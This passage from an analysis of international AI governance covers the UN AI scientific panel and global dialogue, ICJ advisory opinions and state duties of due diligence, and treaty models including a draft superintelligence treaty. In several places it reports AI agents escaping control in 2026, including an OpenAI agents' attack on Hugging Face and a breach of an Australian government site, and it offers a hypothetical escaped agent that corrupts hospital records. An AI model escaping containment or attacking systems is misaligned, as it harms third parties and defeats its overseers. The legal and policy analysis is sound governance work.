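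The Assembly addressed military AI separately in Resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, he then published his first report on the subject, and in 2025 the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026. SIPRI judged that many of these conversations were still exploratory.

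Resolution 79/325 did the most for frontier AI because it set up bodies that keep working between debates. Spain's foreign ministry said its adoption by consensus showed broad international support. The United States did not ask for a vote, although Kratsios first spoke against global governance in the Security Council a month later.

### The scientific panel

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to speak for their governments. Their main task is to write a yearly report reviewing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They have to make it relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. They can also update the Assembly up to twice a year, and did so at an informal meeting on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

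Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Most are AI experts, but Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is also a member. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, come from universities. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, therefore hold only four of the 40 seats. This helps the panel's standing with other states but may limit how much its members know about work inside the leading companies.

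The United States forced a vote on the appointments and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the "non-transparent way" in which Guterres had chosen the panel and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Reviewing research gives the panel no authority over anyone, so her second objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to. Her complaint about transparency is more reasonable, and Britain, a US ally, had a related concern. It voted for the panel but asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

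Ukraine abstained because of the panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote, so fewer governments actively supported the panel than the result suggests. Its supporters still included America's European and Asian allies, China and Russia.

The panel's brief on AI agents, which covered the Hugging Face attack, was an early test of the panel's usefulness. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel published it in September 2026, as the Assembly's new session opened. The brief came out about two months after the attack, which is fast for the UN, and gave diplomats an account from a UN body days before the Council met on frontier AI. A yearly report alone would have been too slow to do this.

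But the panel cannot demand a company's records, so a company that wanted to hide an accident could probably hide it from the panel too. OpenAI, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had all published reports on the attack in August. If OpenAI had kept the details to itself, the panel would have had much less to review.

### The global dialogue

Governments meet each year to discuss AI at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which alternates between Geneva and New York. It was launched at a meeting in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *The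 EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number at more than 170 countries.

The co-chairs did not negotiate a declaration. They wrote a summary in their own names, with four areas where they saw governments beginning to agree. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and gain the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
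- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially protect children from harm.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these four points covers loss of control, testing before release or incident reporting. This is partly because the session finished days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and partly because most governments came to discuss other subjects. The Assembly's work has legitimacy because it is open to every state, but this also means that frontier risk has to share two days of discussion with electricity, skills and access.

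The second session, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 according to Jahangir and Hendrix, could produce more. Under Resolution 79/325, its co-chairs will consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". These understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy in which UN members first promised to create the panel and the dialogue. An earlier draft of the resolution provided for negotiations on a formal declaration, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Negotiators replaced those with consultations, probably partly to reach consensus.

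Governments that care about loss of control could use those consultations to get incident reporting or shared testing methods recognised as a priority. The United States could refuse to agree, but it cannot stop the co-chairs from recording what other governments support. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the dialogue a rare opportunity as places for such cooperation become fewer. Their optimism is fair for a forum that has met so rarely, but it would be hard to sustain if a second session produced only another general summary.

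### The divided vote of November 2026

Russia introduced a draft that autumn to support the panel and the dialogue. The Second Committee, where all UN members can discuss economic questions, approved it on 24 November. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. The text included a paragraph on protecting human rights throughout the life of AI systems. It also warned against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses, according to Vedomosti, another Russian newspaper. The Assembly's final vote was due in December.

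Brazil, China and India were among the 79 states in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the fullest account of the opposition. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance. Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. The reports do not name all 57.

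Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments were using tricks to delay important decisions. His claim fits poorly with February's vote, when nearly all of these governments supported the panel and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Those that supported it were more likely objecting to Russia's text and timing than to the institutions. Some states that didn't oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted for it but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money to help poor countries take part in the second dialogue.

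The vote still damaged the consensus behind the panel and the dialogue. They began with a resolution adopted without a vote, but fifteen months later only 79 states, fewer than half of the UN's members, voted for a text meant to support them. Those 79 votes were 58% of the 136 cast for or against. A recommendation on peace and security would have needed a two-thirds majority, or 91 votes.

### Whether texts that bind nobody matter

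One objection to this work is that a frontier developer can ignore it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes international commitments on AI as soft law, which governments accept without a legal duty to comply. He argues that states still control what gets discussed, what they agree to and what they carry out, even when companies and campaigners take part. He also finds that the texts habitually balance AI's opportunities against its risks. A government can endorse such a text without changing what it does.

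The American record supports him. The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024 and voted against the panel less than two years later. Large majorities have not produced rules on autonomous weapons either. As many as 163 states supported an Assembly resolution on these weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but the Geneva talks of November 2026 ended with only a promise of further discussions (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

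Supporters of the Assembly reply that its texts create information, expectations and institutions that a veto cannot stop. Climate policy offers a good precedent for the argument about information. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, published its first assessment in 1990. The Assembly opened treaty talks that December, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. Shared knowledge did not stop emissions from rising, but it helped governments agree on what they were negotiating about. The AI panel could do the same for loss of control, where governments disagree about the basic probabilities.

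A resolution's influence on international law depends more on which states support it. In 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on the use of outer space, with American and Soviet support, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty made its main principles binding. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence that a legal rule exists, but it gave less weight to a series of resolutions that many states had opposed. By that standard, the two consensus resolutions of 2024 carry more weight than Russia's draft, even though they ask for little. States that want the Assembly to influence the law on frontier AI therefore have a reason to accept weak wording that the United States and China will both support. The Assembly can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion.

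The claim that the Assembly can create institutions is the most convincing. After Russia had repeatedly blocked Council action on Syria, the Assembly voted in December 2016 to create a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, and Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The body cannot prosecute anyone, but it has passed evidence to national prosecutors. The Assembly could create a similar office for AI incidents, to take reports from victims such as Hugging Face or the Australian government and keep the technical records in one place.

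Such an office would depend on people choosing to share what they know. Syrian refugees and activists had brought out documents and photographs that their government wanted to hide, but if a model misbehaves inside an AI company, people outside the company may have no evidence of it.

A permanent member can also withhold funding to weaken an institution it could not veto. The United States is assessed about 22% of the UN's regular budget, and a member loses its Assembly vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions. The panel and the dialogue cost little by UN standards, so other states could cover a shortfall if they wanted to, but Zambia's complaint suggests they had not yet done so.

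Recommending a common definition of an AI incident would be a good use of the Assembly's powers, because it takes little effort and doesn't need American consent. Bengio has already asked governments for such a definition. The Assembly could ask the panel to compare the possible definitions and then recommend one to all states. Even if the United States and China ignored it, Australia, Barbados and the companies that host other people's models could start using it immediately, which would make their incident reports comparable with one another.

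## What states can do through the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice in The Hague can rule on what international law already requires of states on AI. The General Assembly can recommend what states should do, but it has no authority to make such rulings. The Assembly and the Security Council elect the Court's fifteen judges to nine-year terms, and the veto doesn't apply to these votes. UN bodies can ask the Court for non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions, and states can sue each other there.

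### Who can ask for an opinion

The Assembly or the Council can ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question under Article 96 of the Charter. Other UN bodies and specialised agencies can ask only with the Assembly's authorisation, and only about their own field of work. When the World Health Organization asked whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, the Court refused in 1996 because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's field. The UN's telecommunications agency could meet the same objection if it asked about losing control of AI, so a request from the Assembly is safer. Individual states, companies and campaign groups cannot request an opinion.

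In practice, a simple majority of the General Assembly has been enough to request an advisory opinion. The Assembly sent the Court its own question about nuclear weapons in 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, which was less than two-thirds of the votes cast. The United States and China could vote against a request on AI in the Assembly but could not veto it. They could probably veto one in the Council, which has asked for an opinion only once, on Namibia.

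The judges may decline a request for an advisory opinion only for "compelling reasons", and they have never found any. In the climate case, one participant objected that answering would make the Court a legislator. The judges replied that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate", according to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

### Who can be sued

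The Court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can agree to submit a particular case, or they may already belong to a treaty that sends disputes about its meaning to the Court. A state can also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in any dispute with another state that has done the same. All 193 UN members are parties to the Court's Statute, but only 74 have made such a declaration, according to a 2025 UN budget document.

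Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 74 states that accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* marks the French and American declarations as ended and does not list China or Russia. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Among other countries with AI companies, Canada, Germany and Japan accept compulsory jurisdiction, but South Korea and the United Arab Emirates do not.

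Australia therefore could not sue the United States over the breach of its Medicare statistics site unless the United States agreed or a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction. A suitable treaty would be hard to find. Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention go to the Security Council. The United States has old friendship treaties with countries such as Japan and Germany that allow disputes to go to the Court, but these treaties mainly protect trade, investment and property.

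Even Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction is limited, although its legal adviser, Langrish, cited it in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter* as proof of British support for the Court. Britain's declaration accepting jurisdiction, published as the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, so Australia, India, Nigeria and Barbados cannot use it. Other states must give Britain six months' notice of a claim, and Britain can change the declaration with immediate effect, so it could block an unwelcome case during the notice period. According to the UK Government's *International Court of Justice* (2017), Britain added the notice requirement and a limit on nuclear cases after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament.

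### How Vanuatu obtained the climate opinion

The best model for a request on AI is the request for an advisory opinion on climate change, which a group of Pacific law students began campaigning for in 2019. Palau had announced a similar plan in 2011, but it never reached a vote. Vanuatu's government took up the students' idea in 2021, formed a drafting group with states from several regions, and kept the questions general enough to avoid naming any country. By March 2023 the request had 132 co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus, and most speakers welcomed it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*.

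The Assembly asked the Court what duties states have to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are if a breach causes significant harm. The Court held two weeks of hearings in December 2024 and answered on 23 July 2025, nearly 28 months after the request. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) describes record participation by states and international organisations. The opinion was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history, according to the American Society of International Law. An American and a Chinese judge joined it, although judges do not represent their governments.

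Four parts of the opinion matter most for AI:

- A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant environmental harm. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that made a proper effort is not in breach just because harm occurred.
- Due diligence includes laws that cover private companies, and monitoring and enforcement to make those laws work. A state may also have to assess risks beforehand and to notify and consult other states.
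- The more likely and more serious the harm, the more a state must do. Governments with greater resources must do more than poorer ones, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse ignoring a plausible risk.
- The duty to protect the climate is owed to all states. A state that has suffered no damage can still demand that a breach stop, but cannot claim compensation for itself.

The judges also said that non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires, which gives the Assembly's work on AI more legal value. If the scientific panel described good practice for containing agents and most governments endorsed it, a host state that ignored that practice would find it harder to claim it had been diligent.

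In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to support the Court's climate opinion. The United States and Russia voted against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). 24 Chasa reports that the American delegate objected to what she considered improper political demands about fossil fuels, and that India, Nigeria and Türkiye abstained. The International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action* predicts that lawyers will rely on the opinion in future climate cases. So far the opinion has not won the support of the United States, which let the request for it pass without a vote in 2023 but, under a new president, opposed the result in 2026.

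### The nuclear weapons opinion

The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. The Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. The judges found that no rule specifically authorised this and, by eleven votes to three, that no rule banned it completely. They split seven to seven on the main conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote. The Court concluded that using or threatening to use the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

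The difference between the two opinions has a lot to do with the law available to the judges. On climate, they could rely on treaties that almost every state had joined, an established rule against polluting other countries, and decades of agreed science. When they considered nuclear weapons, a few great powers had defence policies that depended on keeping the question open.

A question about how governments supervise civilian AI developers would resemble the climate request, but the Court would have much less law to apply. If the question also covered military AI, the United States, China and Russia would treat it as a question about their defences, and the judges might avoid the hardest part, as they did when asked about nuclear weapons.

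The 1996 opinion did contain one unanimous finding against the nuclear powers, that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands relied on this duty when it sued Britain, India and Pakistan in 2014. The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 without deciding whether those governments had complied.

### When a state answers for a private developer

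A state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials, of anyone to whom it has given governmental powers, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct it later adopts as its own.

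The Court has set a high standard for control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because nobody had proved that the US government had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, an escaped OpenAI agent's actions would not count as acts of the United States just because the government had a defence contract with the company or had tested its models. They probably would count if a US intelligence agency had chosen the agent's target.

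A victim therefore has a better chance of showing that the host state failed in its own duty. According to the climate opinion, the claimant then does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the state. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for damage to land across the border caused by fumes from a private smelter.

*Corfu Channel*, the Court's first case, extends the idea beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. After the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution blaming Albania, the Council recommended that the two states take their dispute to the Court. The judges never established who had laid the mines, but they found that Albania must have known about them. They held that Albania should have warned the ships, because a state may not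 knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

It is uncertain how far this rule covers software. Japan and the Netherlands have said that states owe due diligence in cyberspace, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to show a general legal obligation. The detailed duties in the climate opinion concern the environment, which does not include computer systems such as a hospital's. An advisory opinion would be most useful on this point, because almost any claim about AI harm depends on it.

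Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law, so it would apply to AI even though scientists disagree about the probability of extinction.

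The Court's climate opinion, delivered a few months later, supports part of this. The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence, but within environmental law, as a guide to applying an existing duty. That falls short of what Druzin and colleagues' argument requires. Human rights treaties are also harder to use for victims abroad, because they mainly protect people in a state's own territory or under its control. The article is a serious argument for where the law might go, but a government would be rash to assume that the Court already agrees.

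### A hypothetical case about hospitals

Suppose a Canadian company trains an AI agent and tests it on its own servers. The agent escapes through a badly configured network, enters the computer systems of Costa Rica's public hospitals and corrupts patient records. Doctors cancel operations, and several patients die. Costa Rica sues Canada. The table shows what Costa Rica would have to prove.

| What Costa Rica must show | Its best evidence | Canada's best reply |
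|---|---|---|
| The Court has jurisdiction | Both states have accepted it in general declarations | Regulating Canadian companies is a purely Canadian matter |
| Canada had a duty to prevent this kind of harm | *Corfu Channel*, and the climate opinion by analogy | Those cases concern mines and pollution |
| Canada knew of the danger, or should have known | Published reports on the agents that escaped in 2026 | This agent had passed every safety test |
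| Canada did not take reasonable steps | It had no law on containing agents or reporting escapes | It had a law, and the company secretly broke it |
| The failure caused the damage | The agent's logs and the hospitals' records | The hospitals had ignored known security flaws |

Costa Rica could establish a breach without proving what is in the last row, because a state can breach its duty without causing damage. It would have to prove it to win compensation, because the Court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the injury. Weak hospital security could reduce the award, but it would not necessarily defeat the claim, since the Court accepts that damage can have several causes.

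The fourth row would probably decide the case. If Canada had required containment tests and inspected laboratories, it could win even though its company had caused the deaths. If it had done nothing after the incidents of 2026, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen another. Costa Rica's main practical problem would be getting the agent's logs, which the company would hold. It could also cite *Corfu Channel* on this point, since the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the direct evidence.

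Which state hosts the company matters even more than the facts. If the company were American or Chinese, the case would fail at the first row unless the host state agreed to appear. If it were British, Costa Rica could sue the United Kingdom but Australia could not. And if the developer had published the model and an unknown person in a fourth country had set it loose, Costa Rica might have a stronger claim against that country than against Canada.

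The Court can order urgent provisional measures before it decides a case. For example, it can order a government to stop a company from running an agent. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, less than three weeks after Ukraine filed its case. Russia ignored the order. Canada, like Britain, requires six months' notice before a state files a case against it, so Costa Rica could not ask for such an order until long after the emergency.

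### A question on AI

No government appears to have proposed asking the Court about AI. The Center on International Cooperation does not mention such a proposal in its review of AI at the Assembly's September 2026 session, and neither do press reports from that week. A scholar may have made one somewhere less visible. Druzin and colleagues come close by asking what the law requires, but their article discusses the duty itself, not who should take it to the Court.

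A request modelled on Vanuatu's might read:

> (a) What are the obligations of States under international law to prevent artificial intelligence systems developed or operated within their jurisdiction, including by private actors, from causing significant harm to other States?
>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for States that breach these obligations, with respect to States that suffer such harm?

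The wording leaves out extinction because a question about ordinary serious harm lets the judges start from *Corfu Channel* and say how the duty grows with the danger. It also names no company or country. If the Assembly asked whether the United States was responsible for the Australian breach, the United States would object that the Assembly was putting it on trial without its consent. The Court has rejected similar objections, but they lose votes for a request. Sponsors might still want to exclude military AI expressly, since the current draft would cover it.

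The request could fail in the Assembly. Far fewer states there backed Russia's draft on the scientific panel in November 2026 than had backed the panel itself in February. States such as India and Nigeria might suspect that a duty to prevent harm would become an excuse to restrict their developers. The sponsors could point out that, under the climate opinion, richer and more capable states must do more.

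The greater danger is that the judges give a vague answer. They could say that states must act with due diligence according to their capabilities, but leave open whether this requires testing or licences. In the climate case, they were able to set a strict standard because the science was settled. The AI panel has not yet produced comparable findings on loss of control, and the judges would notice how much the experts disagree.

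The judges could also find that no such duty exists, and the United States could then cite the Court whenever another government complained. Because of that risk, and because the wait may be two years or more, sponsors would do better to let the panel publish a thorough assessment first. Meanwhile, they could persuade more governments to state publicly that due diligence applies to AI, which would give the judges evidence of what states believe the law to be.

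### When a state ignores a judgment

Article 94 of the Charter obliges states to comply with judgments in their own cases. If the losing state refuses, the winner can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment. The Council has never ordered any, and a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

Nicaragua tested this in 1986. It had sued the United States in 1984 over its support for the contras and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost, and refused to take part in the rest of the case. It also ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the Court found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and ordered it to stop and to pay reparations. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Council, where the United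 States vetoed two draft resolutions calling for compliance, one in July and one in October. The Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but the United States never paid. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991.

States without a veto often comply. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for environmental damage and related costs in a border area, and Nicaragua paid. A judgment about AI would probably have similar authority over a host state such as Canada, which has its own reasons to want other countries to obey the Court.

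Advisory opinions cannot be enforced, but permanent members sometimes respond to them. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which it had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. Britain dismissed the opinion as non-binding, but in 2025 it signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty. It had other reasons for signing, including the legal security of the military base it shares with the United States there. Mauritius still obtained through an opinion what it could not have won by suing, because Britain's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth members. A state harmed by an American AI agent would be in much the same position, except that the United States has shown less concern than Britain about going against the Court.

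## What states can do through treaties, coalitions and their own laws

States that cannot override a veto in the Council, or sue the United States or China at the Court, can still sign treaties with each other, form coalitions, and use their own laws and exports to pressure AI companies. It is unclear whether any of these measures would make frontier AI safer if the states that host the developers stay out.

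### Treaties that great powers did not join

The 1997 landmine treaty came about after governments revising the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' rules on mines failed to agree on a ban in 1996. Canada invited willing states to negotiate one separately, and they had a treaty ready to sign fourteen months later. Supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty went through the General Assembly, which voted to open negotiations over the objections of most nuclear powers.

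| | Landmine treaty (1997) | Nuclear ban treaty (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 | Just over 70 by late 2025 |
| Who stayed out | China, Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan and others | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |
| What members gave up | More than 55 million stockpiled mines | No warheads, since no member had any |
| Measured effect | Recorded casualties fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but passed 6,000 in 2024 | No visible effect on arsenals |

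The casualty figures also cover other explosives left behind by war, and they fell partly because wars ended and donors paid for clearance. The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence that the landmine treaty worked. The treaty also seems to have influenced some governments that never joined. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024.

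The landmine treaty did more than the nuclear ban treaty because dozens of its members owned mines and could give them up, while the nuclear treaty's members had no nuclear weapons. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, since most of the leading developers are in two countries. But unlike nuclear powers, AI companies want to sell their products everywhere. Countries without a frontier developer could therefore agree to buy only models that independent experts had tested, share incident reports, and let victims sue developers in their courts. Such a treaty would put pressure on American companies even if the United States never signed it.

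Members can also leave a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Governments that limited their own AI industries under a treaty would be similarly tempted to leave if a rival stayed outside it.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same convention under which efforts to ban landmines failed. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. After years without a treaty, supporters of one took the subject to the General Assembly as well. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and in 2025 it held consultations in New York open to every UN member. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

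The Geneva conference followed in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, so it did not win consensus.

The compromise on autonomous weapons gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

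The Assembly's votes may have helped produce this mandate by showing how few governments were holding out, though this is unproven. Supporters could also leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty by majority vote, as they did on nuclear weapons. They have stayed because a ban without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the armies most likely to use the weapons. Governments that want binding rules on frontier AI will also have to choose between a weak treaty that host states accept and a strong one that they ignore.

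### How the nuclear agency refers a violation

Several proposals for AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency inspects nuclear sites, but it depends on the Security Council to punish a state that breaks the rules. A case goes through four steps:

1. Inspectors report a suspected violation to the agency's director general, who passes it to the board of governors.
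2. The board, which has 35 member states and no veto, decides by vote whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement.
3. The board calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. The Council decides whether to act, and the veto applies.

North Korea was an early test. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and it refused to let them visit two further sites. The board referred the case to the Council in April 1993, although China voted against. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate, with China abstaining. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the board referred it again the next month. The Council imposed its first major sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

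The Council acted sooner on Iran. The board reported Iran in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with all five permanent members in favour, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Most of these sanctions ended after Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015.

The 2015 deal also let any permanent member use its veto to restore sanctions on Iran. If a government in the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken its promises, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not by themselves stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid, and they can weaken the sanctions by not enforcing them.

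By then the dispute had also led to war. In June 2025 the board again found that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. Referral had given the Council good evidence for almost twenty years, but the evidence did not settle the dispute peacefully.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred North Korea and Iran to the Security Council, and neither had a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, though they allow some voluntarily. If an AI agency modelled on the IAEA referred the United States or China to the Council, that country could veto any enforcement action. The Iran deal had a clause that restored UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto couldn't block their return. A similar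 clause for AI would solve the problem only if both countries had accepted it in advance.

### Draft treaties on frontier AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI. The treaty is meant to stop progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would create a new body with its own veto. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks the present AI race is likely to lead to humanity's destruction.

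Their limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, fewer than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and allow runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> only with approval and monitoring. To catch cheats, they would require anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility.

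An Executive Council would run the system, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical staff. If one member accused another of cheating, Article XI would give the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this didn't settle the matter, the Executive Council could order an inspection, demand that the government give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

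But the draft requires consensus for an inspection and does not exclude the accused state from the decision. If the United States suspected a secret laboratory in China, China would have to agree to the search. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

Article XII covers cases where all this fails. It would let a single member take "protective actions" against anyone close to building superintelligence, including states that never joined. These actions range from sabotaging computers to bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member should first try milder steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member would not need the Security Council's permission, so a veto there would not block the action. The Executive Council would review the action, and other members would promise not to retaliate if it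 met the treaty's conditions.

This is legally doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is far from an attack. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of states that did not sign it. Bombing a data centre in one of those states without the Council's approval would probably breach the Charter, which overrides other treaties. The threat would also be credible mainly against weaker states, because an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

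Other members would gain something from the draft. If the Medicare breach had involved an activity that the treaty covered, Australia could have demanded an explanation within five days. But amendments would take effect once the Executive Council agreed on them, even if every other member objected. Mottley's complaint about rules that small states cannot shape would apply at least as strongly here as to the Security Council.

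Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, other states matter mainly because they could undermine a US–China agreement later.

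Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers using trade to enforce AI rules. He compares four possible institutions: national rules on frontier training, an international agency to monitor those rules, an agreement on advanced chips, and a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies. Under the chip agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulation. Exporting countries could refuse a shipment without asking the Security Council.

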